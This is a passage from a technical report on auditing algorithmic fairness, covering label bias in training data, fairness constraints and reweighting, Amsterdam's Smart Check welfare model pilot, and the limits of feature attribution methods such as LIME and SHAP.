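| Chest X-rays, by sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Employment, by race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

In the income data, changing one in five of women's positive labels to negative did as much damage as removing every woman from the training set. Label bias did much less damage in the employment and COMPAS data, where proxies for group membership were weak, because a model that can't distinguish the groups can't easily apply the lower labels to only one of them. In the employment data, the biased labels also lowered the true positive rate of the advantaged group, so the gap between the groups stayed small while the model got worse for both.

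The experiments have two limits. First, the researchers kept the flaws they added out of the test data, but any flaws already in the data remained. The original COMPAS labels, for example, reflect whom the police arrest. Second, deleting a group does little harm when the same inputs predict success in both groups. This was roughly true in most of these datasets but may not be in others.

An employer with too few women in its data may respond by adding more old applications. If the same recruiters made those decisions, the new records will carry the same bias. When Ceccon and colleagues changed a fifth of the positive labels, the gap was smaller in six of eight comparisons if they left the disadvantaged group out altogether. Most of these differences were within the range of random variation, so they support checking the labels before adding records but hardly justify excluding anyone.

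### Which measures survive biased labels

Fairness measures also differ in how well they withstand biased labels. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) considered a firm that sets a threshold for each group so that its decisions satisfy a chosen measure on biased data. They worked out whether the decisions would still satisfy it on correct data.

| Flaw in the data | Equal selection rates | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
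|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable members of the disadvantaged group labelled unsuitable | Still met | Still met | Violated |
| Unsuitable members of the advantaged group labelled suitable | Still met | Violated in general | Still met |
| Inputs that understate the disadvantaged group's suitability | Violated in general | Violated in general | Violated in general |

Neither kind of label error affects selection rates, because calculating them requires no labels. The effect on other measures depends on which group of people is mislabelled. If recruiters overlook suitable women at random, the women still labelled suitable are a representative sample of all suitable women, so the true positive rate for women is correct. The false positive rate is distorted because the women labelled unsuitable now include some who are suitable. Label errors can still lead to poor decisions when a model satisfies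 a fairness measure. In the first case, the firm raises its threshold for both groups and selects fewer people than it should.

The theorem assumes that recruiters overlook suitable women at the same rate whatever their applications contain. In the hiring example, the screener advanced 70% of the women labelled suitable. If the ten overlooked women were a random sample of suitable women, it would have advanced about seven of them, and correcting the labels would leave the false negative rate at 30% and halve the false positive rate to 10%. But the screener advanced only two, so the correction left the false positive rate at 20% and raised the false negative rate to 40%. This second pattern is more likely when recruiters mark women down for something visible in the application, such as an employment gap, because a model trained on their decisions learns to reject the same women. An auditor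 therefore shouldn't rely on the true positive rate without some idea of how the recruiters made their mistakes.

### Labels that create a false disparity

Poor labels can also make a fair system look biased. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, tested whether speech recognition software from Amazon, Google and Microsoft worked equally well for rural and urban speakers in India. They recorded 112 students who spoke English as a second language and hired experienced transcribers to write down what the students said. The error rate was the number of words the software substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words in the human transcript.

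The software did much worse for rural students than for urban students when measured against the first transcripts. The researchers then corrected the transcripts twice, first to undo changes to grammar and then to restore filler words and unfinished words, and the gap disappeared.

The transcribers, who lived in cities, had tidied the rural students' grammar despite instructions not to. The software had transcribed the same sentences faithfully, and the audit had counted each difference as a software error. The study was small, and the same team corrected the transcripts and compared the results. But the cause is specific and plausible, and it could affect any audit in which people from one group write the reference answers for another. Mishra and Gorana describe correcting the transcripts as rigorous but expensive, so an auditor might skip it.

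### What an auditor can do

The easiest step is to report selection rates, which need no labels and cover every applicant, including those the company rejected. But they don't show whether a gap between groups reflects real differences in suitability.

The next cheapest is to calculate how much label bias it would take to change the conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed bounds for this purpose. Write TP, FP, TN and FN for the numbers of true and false positives and negatives in a group, and suppose that h people labelled negative should have been positive. Then

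(FP − h) / (FP + TN − h) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ FP / (FP + TN − h)

FN / (FN + TP + h) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (FN + h) / (FN + TP + h)

The lower limits apply if the system advanced all h people, and the upper limits if it rejected them all. For the women in the hiring example, with h = 10, the false positive rate lies between 4% and 24%, so it could be above or below the men's 20%. The false negative rate lies between 24% and 44%. The lowest it could be for any h is 23%, still above the men's 20%, and that would require the recruiters to have overlooked exactly the 12 women whom the screener advanced but the recruiters didn't call. The finding that the screener misses a larger share of suitable women than of suitable men therefore holds, provided that the men's labels are right and no woman got a call she didn't merit.

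Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS because arrests record crime unevenly. In surveys, White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. If the two groups in Broward County really reoffended at the same rate, and the police missed more of the White offenders, the bounds would put the false positive rate for White defendants between about 5% and 29%, below the 45% for Black defendants. Their false negative rate would be between 37% and 60%, above the 28% for Black defendants. The error rates would therefore differ even with equal reoffending. The calculation takes little work, but whoever uses it has to defend the value of h and the assumption that the other group's labels are correct.

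Relabelling a sample takes more work but provides actual evidence about h. In the hiring example, the auditor could remove names and other signs of sex from the 200 applications and ask two experienced recruiters to judge them again, without seeing the earlier decisions or the screener's scores. If each recruiter spends five minutes per application, this takes about 33 hours in total. The applications would still contain proxies for sex, and the new recruiters may share the old ones' prejudices about employment gaps.

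Software can help choose which labels to review. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested a method that flags labels that look wrong given the rest of the data. As the researchers corrupted one group's labels more heavily, the share flagged in that group rose from 3.1% to 15.0%, while the share in the other group stayed near 3%. The method works for moderate bias, but if nearly all of a group's labels are biased in the same direction, none of them looks out of place.

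Comparing labels with an independent outcome is a better check than asking for a second opinion. Obermeyer and colleagues compared costs with diagnoses and blood tests, and an employer might use sales figures or the results of a work sample test. Where a true answer exists, *Fairness On The Ground* suggests testing the people who supplied the labels with signal detection theory. This method from psychology measures how well someone distinguishes good cases from bad ones separately from how readily they say yes, so it can reveal a recruiter who sets a higher bar for women. But performance data exist only for people the company hired, and managers' ratings may be as biased as the recruiters' decisions. To learn about the others, the company would have to interview or hire some applicants at random, as Sarah Bana recommended after the pymetrics study, and accept that some of them will be unsuitable.

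Randomised tests provide the strongest evidence of discrimination in the labels. A company can send its recruiters matched fictitious applications and compare the callback rates. If the rates were 19% and 14%, the company would need around 900 applications in each group for the difference to usually reach statistical significance. The test also wastes recruiters' time, and they may resent the deception. It measures how recruiters behave now, which may differ from how they behaved when they created the training data. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) warn that experiments may underestimate discrimination because few aspects of a person are as easy to vary as a name.

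Few companies will pay for more than a few hundred corrected or independent labels. That isn't enough to train most models, so an auditor should reserve them for testing. A company that had tested Sariola and colleagues' rebalanced model only on the original labels might have adjusted it further in favour of young people.

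## Correcting the training data and testing the system in use

A company that finds bias in its data or its model can act at four points.

| Correction | What it changes | What it leaves in place | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the group attribute | The inputs | Proxies and biased labels | The other inputs carry no information about group membership |
| Reweight or resample records | How much each record counts | The labels themselves | The groups are equally suitable, and the bias did not depend on anything else in the application |
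| Constrain the training | Which model the training selects | The labels | The right model would meet the constraint even on the biased data |
| Adjust thresholds by group | The cut-offs | The scores and the ranking within each group | The ranking is right, and the company knows how far the scores are off |

### How a proxy replaces the attribute

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied to the company in past years and were equally suitable. Recruiters called 60% of the men and 30% of the women, and ignored gaps in employment. Of the applicants, 10% of the men and 40% of the women had a gap.

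| | Men called | Women called | Everyone called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 60 of 100 | 120 of 400 | 180 of 500 (36%) |
| No gap | 540 of 900 | 180 of 600 | 720 of 1,500 (48%) |

A model with access to sex would score every man 0.60 and every woman 0.30, so a threshold of 0.45 would advance all the men and none of the women. If the company deletes the sex column, the model can learn only from the last column of the table, so it scores people with a gap 0.36 and everyone else 0.48. It then advances 900 men and 600 women, an impact ratio of 0.67. A gap lowers the score only because most people with gaps are women, even though gaps never influenced the recruiters. For the same reason, 100 men with gaps lose their interviews.

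Deleting the column helped, but much of the bias remained even with a fairly weak proxy. On Ceccon and colleagues' scale of proxy strength, where 0.5 is chance, the employment gap scores 0.65. The company could also delete the employment gap data. In some experiments, Ceccon and colleagues weakened the proxies by removing the strongest predictor of group membership, then the next strongest. Each deletion may also remove information about the job, and the labels stay as biased as before.

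### Reweighting the records

A common form of reweighting gives every combination of group and label its own weight:

weight = (group's share of records × label's share of records) / share of records with both

Women make up half of the records, 45% of all records have a call, and 15% belong to women with a call. Each of those women therefore gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.15, or 1.5. Women without a call get 0.79, men with a call 0.75 and men without one 1.38. The weighted call rate is 45% for both sexes and for people with and without a gap, so the weighted data give no basis for penalising gaps. Resampling achieves much the same by duplicating some records and deleting others.

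The correction succeeds here because the recruiters treated all women equally badly. Suppose they had still called 300 women but held gaps against them, calling 60 of the 400 women with a gap and 240 of the 600 without. The weights would stay the same because they depend only on the totals. But the weighted call rate would be 30% for people with a gap and 50% for the rest, and the model would still reject everyone with a gap. Equal call rates in the training data can therefore hide a remaining bias, as they did in Sariola and colleagues' test with résumés.

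### When a constraint recovers the right model

Ordinary training selects the model that makes the fewest errors on the training labels. Constrained training does the same, but only among models that meet a fairness requirement. If the labels are biased, some of the "errors" are correct decisions, so the constraint may not reduce accuracy as developers usually expect. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a constraint can then lead to exactly the model that unbiased data would have produced.

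Their theorem concerns an advantaged group A, whose records are correct, and a disadvantaged group B, which is a share r of the population. The best possible rule selects the same share of each group and misclassifies a random fraction η of each. Biased recruiters then relabel each suitable member of B as unsuitable with probability ν. If most of the people in B whom the best rule would select are labeled unsuitable, ordinary training makes fewer apparent errors by rejecting everyone in B.

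Now add the requirement that both groups have the same true positive rate on the biased labels, which researchers call equal opportunity. It helps for two reasons:

1. The best rule still meets the requirement, because mislabelling suitable people at random leaves its true positive rate unchanged.
2. A model can reject everyone in B only if it also rejects everyone in A. Group A's labels are correct, so that would cause a great many errors.

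With label bias alone, the constraint recovers the best rule as long as

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

If half of a company's applicants are women, η is 0.2 and recruiters overlook 70% of suitable women, the left side is 0.04 and the constraint works. If they overlook 80%, the left side is −0.04, and the constrained model with the fewest apparent errors rejects everybody. The constraint can correct for more severe bias when the disadvantaged group is smaller. If the group makes up a quarter of applicants or less and η is below one third, the constraint works unless recruiters overlook every suitable member.

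A constraint can also succeed where reweighting fails. Suppose group B has 400 members, of whom 100 are suitable. The company has lost the records of 200 unsuitable members, and recruiters have mislabelled 50 of the suitable ones. That leaves 50 positive labels among 200 records, or 25%, which matches the true rate, so reweighting changes nothing. But a model makes 50 apparent errors whether it selects the 100 suitable people or rejects the whole group. An equal opportunity constraint favours selecting the suitable people, because a model that rejected all of B would also have to reject all of A.

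Other constraints recover the best rule in fewer cases. Requiring equal false positive rates as well works when suitable people are missing from the data, but not when they are labeled unsuitable, because the best rule's correct decisions to select them count as false positives. Requiring equal selection rates fails when suitable people are missing. If half of group B is suitable and half of those people are missing from the data, the best rule selects a third of the remaining records instead of half. Blum and Stangl consider equal selection rates inadequate for label bias too. In their model, however, the best rule would still meet that requirement, which is consistent with what Liao and Naghizadeh found.

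The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal prevalence in the two groups, and a model that can use group membership or infer it. It also assumes that the recruiters' mistakes are unrelated to the contents of the application. If the recruiters mainly overlooked women with employment gaps, most women with positive labels have no gap, and a model can reach the required true positive rate while rejecting women with gaps. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extended the result to any distribution of data, provided that the most accurate model is fair and robust and the bias meets certain conditions. A company can't verify such conditions from the biased records alone, because a lower call rate for women could mean either that the women were less suitable or that the recruiters were prejudiced.

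Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, objects to fairness constraints on principle. He thinks fairness measures should be used as diagnostics, which may reveal that the whole decision process is discriminatory, and not as requirements to satisfy. Blum and Stangl partly answer this objection by justifying the constraint by the accuracy it yields on correct data. That justification depends on their assumptions, and a company that cannot defend them can show only that its fairness figure improved.

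### Moving the thresholds

Liao and Naghizadeh show how biased labels shift the best threshold. A firm that gains as much from a suitable hire as it loses from an unsuitable one should accept anyone with at least a 50% chance of being suitable. If recruiters overlooked a fifth of suitable women at random, a model trained on their decisions would give a woman with a 60% chance a score of only 0.48, and the firm would reject her. Lowering the women's threshold to 0.40 corrects this mistake exactly, but the firm must know that the recruiters overlooked one fifth. If the recruiters had instead penalised career gaps, the lower threshold would mostly admit women without such gaps.

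Separate thresholds also require the firm to know each applicant's group, and they treat applicants differently by group. As a side benefit, linking the thresholds through a fairness constraint gives a firm with few female applicants more incentive to correct their records. Without the constraint, errors in the data on women do not affect decisions about men. With it, those errors distort both thresholds, and the firm loses money on both groups.

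### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam tried several of these corrections on Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined the project together. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical results. The Pulitzer Center republished MIT Technology Review's history of the project as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

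Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, yet more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city was less interested in catching fraudsters than in sparing people debt, since applicants have to repay anything they are overpaid.

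The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits. The city acknowledged that the labels were partly subjective. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up visible contributions from its inputs. The 15 inputs included assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

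The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The city dropped several inputs on the council's advice, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

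To measure fairness, the city used the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports compared this with other measures for the first model:

| | Dutch nationals | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
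| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The gap is smaller on the city's measure than in the false positive rate because, by these figures, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones merited investigation. Even if the city had reduced its measure to 13.7% for both groups, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

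The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for comparison, which few organisations do. They erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

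To correct the model, the city gave more weight in the training data to investigation-worthy applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and did the reverse for applicants who had not merited investigation. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the share of flags that were wrong now differed substantially more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as did the false positive rate between full-time parents and others. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judged applications better than staff did.

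### What the pilot found

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model over about three months. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

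The statistical significance of a 22% difference depends on how common wrong flags were. With 800 applicants of each sex, rates of 10% and 12.2% would give a z of 1.4, which is not significant, while rates of 30% and 36.6% would give 2.8, which is. The evidence is also weaker because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself, and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Accounts also differ on whether people reviewed the same applications as the model. MIT Technology Review reports that they did, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city with no current human decisions for comparison. According to the Algorithm Register, enforcement staff checked each flag afterwards, which may explain the discrepancy.

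In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The team had wanted about another year of testing, but its manager, Paul de Koning, conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, however, the pilot did well on the chosen measures and ended because of the city council's concerns. That account is hard to reconcile with the city's own counts, on which Lighthouse Reports based its analysis.

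On one reading, the process worked, because the city tested the model without consequences for applicants, tried it on a limited number of real cases and stopped within months. The city was also unusually open in running outsiders' code on its own data. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement the newsroom knew of.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, says it used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still went ahead with "fundamentally a bad idea". He had warned, for example, that balancing nationalities would not protect migrant women. By its own estimate, the city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It then went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that going back was also a decision. The city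 has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

The pilot was the main reason the city stopped the system. The expert reviews, the interpretable design and the reweighting had all left the city confident in a model that failed on live applications. If the city had skipped the pilot and launched at full scale, it would have had a well-documented system that investigated more people to no benefit.

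### Why results change after launch

The people a system is used on may differ from those in its training data. Suppose a model flags 60% of applications that deserve investigation and 20% of those that don't. If half of 1,000 applications deserve investigation, the model flags 300 correctly and 100 wrongly. If only 7% do, it flags 42 correctly and 186 wrongly. Lighthouse Reports thinks such a mismatch left Smart Check's threshold too low. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but nobody has explained why the bias changed direction.

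A new threshold can also change the gap between groups. In the example with employment gaps, lowering the threshold from 0.45 to 0.35 would advance everyone and raise the impact ratio from 0.67 to 1.00 without changing the model.

Staff overrides can also create a gap between groups. If a model wrongly flags 40 of 400 people in each of two groups, and reviewers clear 30 of the 40 in one group but only ten in the other, three times as many people in the second group face a needless investigation. In Amsterdam, staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. The city planned to train reviewers not to trust the model too much, but that training alone would not have made their overrides even-handed.

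Updating a model can bring back old problems, and an earlier audit does not cover the new version. If the organisation retrains the model on cases that the previous version flagged, the new data will contain little information about the people that version passed over.

### What monitoring would have to record

The city promised to monitor Smart Check closely. To find out where a disparity arises, an organisation would need to record for every application:

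- the date, inputs, model version, threshold, score and resulting flag
- every later decision by staff, with the reason for any override
- the final outcome and how staff established it
- the applicant's group, stored apart from the file that reviewers see, or a note that it is unknown.

These records still omit the errors in applications that nobody investigated. The organisation would have to check a random sample of unflagged cases, reviewing only the paperwork where possible because a full investigation burdens people who have probably done nothing wrong. If 3% of unflagged applications contain serious errors, a sample of 300 will include about nine, too few to compare groups without combining many months of data. Sending a random share of applications to caseworkers who cannot see the score would preserve the comparison that Amsterdam lost.

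The organisation should decide before launch how large a gap, and over what period, would lead it to stop using the model. It should also monitor groups that the correction did not target. Lighthouse Reports found that the live model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, and the city has confirmed that its own bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

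## Using feature attributions to look for discrimination

Amsterdam could see how much each input added to an applicant's Smart Check score. This is not visible in most models, so organisations use separate software to calculate feature attributions, which divide a prediction among the inputs. An auditor might then check whether race, or a known proxy such as postcode, has a large attribution. The conclusions the auditor can draw depend on how the software calculates the attributions.

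### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which needs only the ability to run the model. To explain the score of one rejected applicant, the software takes four steps:

1. It makes several thousand altered copies of her application, each with a random selection of details removed or replaced.
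2. It runs the model on every copy and records the scores.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a simple linear formula to the weighted scores, using only a handful of inputs.

The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. If f(z) is the model's score for copy z, g(z) is the formula's estimate and π(z) is the weight, LIME looks for the formula that minimises

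Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The program was right 94% of the time on posts it had not seen, so its accuracy gave no sign of a problem. LIME showed that it relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them labelled atheism.

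The formula describes the model only near one application. If the model is far from linear even there, no linear formula will be faithful, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the formula fits. They thought the method fairly robust to the random choice of copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. An auditor can check the effect of sampling by running LIME again with new copies and seeing whether the same inputs rank highest.

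### Averaging over every order

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to explain model predictions under the name SHAP. The calculation starts from the average score of all applicants, reveals one applicant's inputs one at a time, and records how the expected score changes at each step. These changes can depend on the order, so an input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

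Suppose a screener uses two inputs, employment gaps and experience, and lowers the score for a gap mainly when the applicant also has little experience. The average score is 0.50. The expected score is 0.40 for someone known to have a gap, 0.44 for someone known to have little experience, and 0.20 for someone known to have both.

| Order of revealing | Change credited to the gap | Change credited to experience |
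|---|---|---|
| Gap first | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Experience first | −0.24 | −0.06 |
| Average | −0.17 | −0.13 |

The two averages add up to −0.30, the difference between this applicant's score and the average score.

For any number of inputs, let F be the full set and v(S) the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

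where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. In the example both fractions are one half. Fifteen inputs, as in Smart Check, have 32,768 possible sets, so software often estimates the values from a sample.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions of this kind that add up to the score, give zero to an absent input, and never decrease for an input when the model changes to rely on it more. These properties are good reasons for the method's popularity, but none of them concerns fairness.

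If the model is a weighted sum and the software treats the inputs as independent, the formula reduces to the input's weight times its distance from the average:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

### How race can get zero when the gap is 0.34

Suppose a lender scores applicants on their postcode and income, each scaled from 0 to 1:

score = 0.6 × postcode + 0.4 × income

Race is not an input. Half of the applicants belong to racial group A and half to group B.

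| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average postcode value | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Average income value | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Mean score | 0.72 | 0.38 |

Take an applicant from group B with exactly that group's average values. Across all applicants, both inputs average 0.55, so her attributions are

postcode: 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.55) = −0.15

income: 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.55) = −0.02

race: 0

The attributions and the overall average score of 0.55 add up to her score of 0.38. The explanation is perfectly faithful, since the formula does not include race. Yet the groups' mean scores differ by 0.34, and a threshold of 0.5 would approve the typical applicant from group A and reject the typical applicant from group B.

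Feature attributions describe how a model uses its inputs, but they do not measure disparity between groups, which also depends on how those inputs are distributed in each group.

Even the zero depends on how the software treats related inputs. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) so that knowing one input changes the expected values of the others, and they treat independence as a convenient approximation. Suppose the auditor adds race as an input that the model ignores. In the extreme case where everyone in a racial group has the same postcode and income, an applicant's race, postcode or income would each be enough to reveal her score. The original definition would then give each of the three a third of the −0.17, but if the software assumes independence, race gets zero. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures what race reveals about the score and the second measures what the formula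 uses, so a report has to state which one the auditor ran.

### Whether a different input would have changed the score

An attribution of zero for postcode can also mislead an applicant into thinking that her address made no difference. She gets a zero if her postcode value is exactly 0.55, even though postcode has the largest weight in the formula.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of inference is unreliable in general. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the score and a baseline, such as the average score. Second, when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties. For neural networks of realistic complexity,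 no rule for interpreting such attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing at determining whether raising an input would raise or lower the score, or whether the input matters at all.

The problem arises even in a model with a single input. Suppose a screener looks only at the length of an applicant's employment gap. The average score is 0.5, and an applicant with a six-month gap also scores 0.5. The attributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, so the gap gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Its attribution would be zero whether the score for a seven-month gap stayed at 0.5 or fell to 0.1.

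The theorem is about guarantees across all models of a certain type, and an individual model may behave much better. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, so the problem isn't confined to contrived cases. Linear models are an exception, because an auditor can recover a feature's weight by dividing its attribution by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, provided that difference isn't zero.

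For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and rerunning the model. An auditor who can submit queries should generally prefer this to any attribution, because it shows directly how the output changes. But changing one proxy at a time can miss the joint effect of several.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated inputs. It proposes attributing the score to groups of inputs instead. The lender would then report one number for postcode and income together, rather than one for each.

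### When explanation methods disagree

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, applied four feature attribution methods to a neural network's prediction that a patient was diabetic. A gradient-based method, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in each input, ranked a family history score first. SHAP ranked blood glucose first and counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes. LIME and Integrated Gradients counted body mass index as evidence for diabetes, but they differed on whether insulin or blood pressure was the main evidence against it.

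The methods can disagree even when they all work correctly, because they measure different things. SHAP compares the patient with an average over the data, while LIME fits a line to artificial patients who resemble this one. This is a problem for audits because an organisation could run all four methods and publish the result that makes its model look best. As with error measures, the remedy is to name the method before seeing the results.

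An auditor could also try to find out which explanation is the most faithful. Researchers have proposed several measures.

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a known answer | Compare the explanation's top inputs with the model's true weights | True weights are available only for simple models |
| Prediction gap, important inputs | Alter the inputs ranked highest; the score should change a lot | The altered cases may resemble no real person |
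| Prediction gap, unimportant inputs | Alter the inputs ranked lowest; the score should hardly change | The same |
| AXE | Predict the model's decision for each person from others with similar values on the top inputs | An input can predict the decision without being used |

In the lending example, moving the group B applicant's postcode to the average changes her score by 0.15, while moving her income to the average changes it by 0.02. An explanation that ranks postcode first therefore passes both prediction-gap tests. Rawal and colleagues object that the result depends on how the auditor alters the inputs, and that with a suitable choice the first test reproduces SHAP or LIME exactly and so gives that method full marks. Measures of agreement can also be too coarse, because they look only at signs and rankings. They give an explanation the same mark whether the linear model it explains has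 weights of 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.5 and 0.3.

Rawal and colleagues developed AXE to avoid these problems by using only real cases. In their tests on models built to hide their use of protected attributes, AXE identified the correct explanation every time. The possibility of such models gives auditors another reason to control their own evidence. But AXE has the opposite flaw to the attribution of zero for race. Race predicts the lender's scores well, so an explanation that named race would do well on AXE even though the formula never uses it. That could help an auditor looking for disparities, but it makes AXE a poor test of faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation shows what drove the output.

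Average faithfulness can also hide a difference between groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, reports evidence that explanations are systematically of lower quality for demographic minorities. It attributes the problem partly to unbalanced data and partly to explanations that fit the model poorly. Suppose a simplified explanation reproduces the model's decision for 95% of men and 80% of women, and women are a tenth of the applicants. The overall figure is 93.5%, but the explanation is wrong for one woman in five. An auditor should calculate faithfulness separately for each group, as with error rates.

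### Why rankings change when a model is retrained

Many reports on models rank the inputs by their average attribution. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no such ranking can have all of three desirable properties when inputs are correlated:

- **Faithful:** whenever the model gives one input a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts it higher.
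- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, with no ties.

Training usually involves some randomness, for example in which records the software samples at each step. The theorem assumes that when two inputs are correlated, some training runs produce a model that relies more on the first input, and other runs produce one that relies more on the second.

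To prove this, suppose that model 1 relies more on postcode and model 2 relies more on income. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models. If that feature is postcode, the ranking is not faithful to model 2, and if it is income, the ranking is not faithful to model 1. No ranking can therefore have all three properties.

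Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. In doing so, they also found and corrected two inconsistencies in the assumptions they had first used for their wider theory. The core theorem needs only the assumption about training runs.

Caraker and colleagues then applied the result to audits for proxies. Suppose postcode and income are strongly correlated and, averaged over many training runs, equally important. An audit of a single model will rank postcode above income about half of the time, so the researchers call such an audit a coin flip. Two auditors who examine separately trained models will reach opposite conclusions with probability one half.

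Chance affects the ranking when the lender trains the model, not when the auditor examines it. A deployed model's attributions are fixed, so a faithful report that it relies more on postcode is true, but the finding may not hold for the next version. The disparity can also remain when the ranking changes. If retraining swapped the lender's weights, so that postcode counted for 0.4 and income for 0.6, income would rank first. The gap between the groups would fall from 0.34 to 0.26 (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1), which is still large. A comparison of mean scores would find the gap in both versions.

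To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated inputs changed places in the ranking in more than a tenth of the models. The 68% is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair, not the share of rankings that are wrong. It was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for the rest, as expected, since more inputs make more pairs that could be unstable.

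Feature attributions become unstable when correlated inputs are also similarly important. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for the rejection from at least one of 25 equally valid models. Correlation alone does not cause instability. In loan data from Lending Club, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, and no pair of inputs was unstable.

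### Averaging over several models

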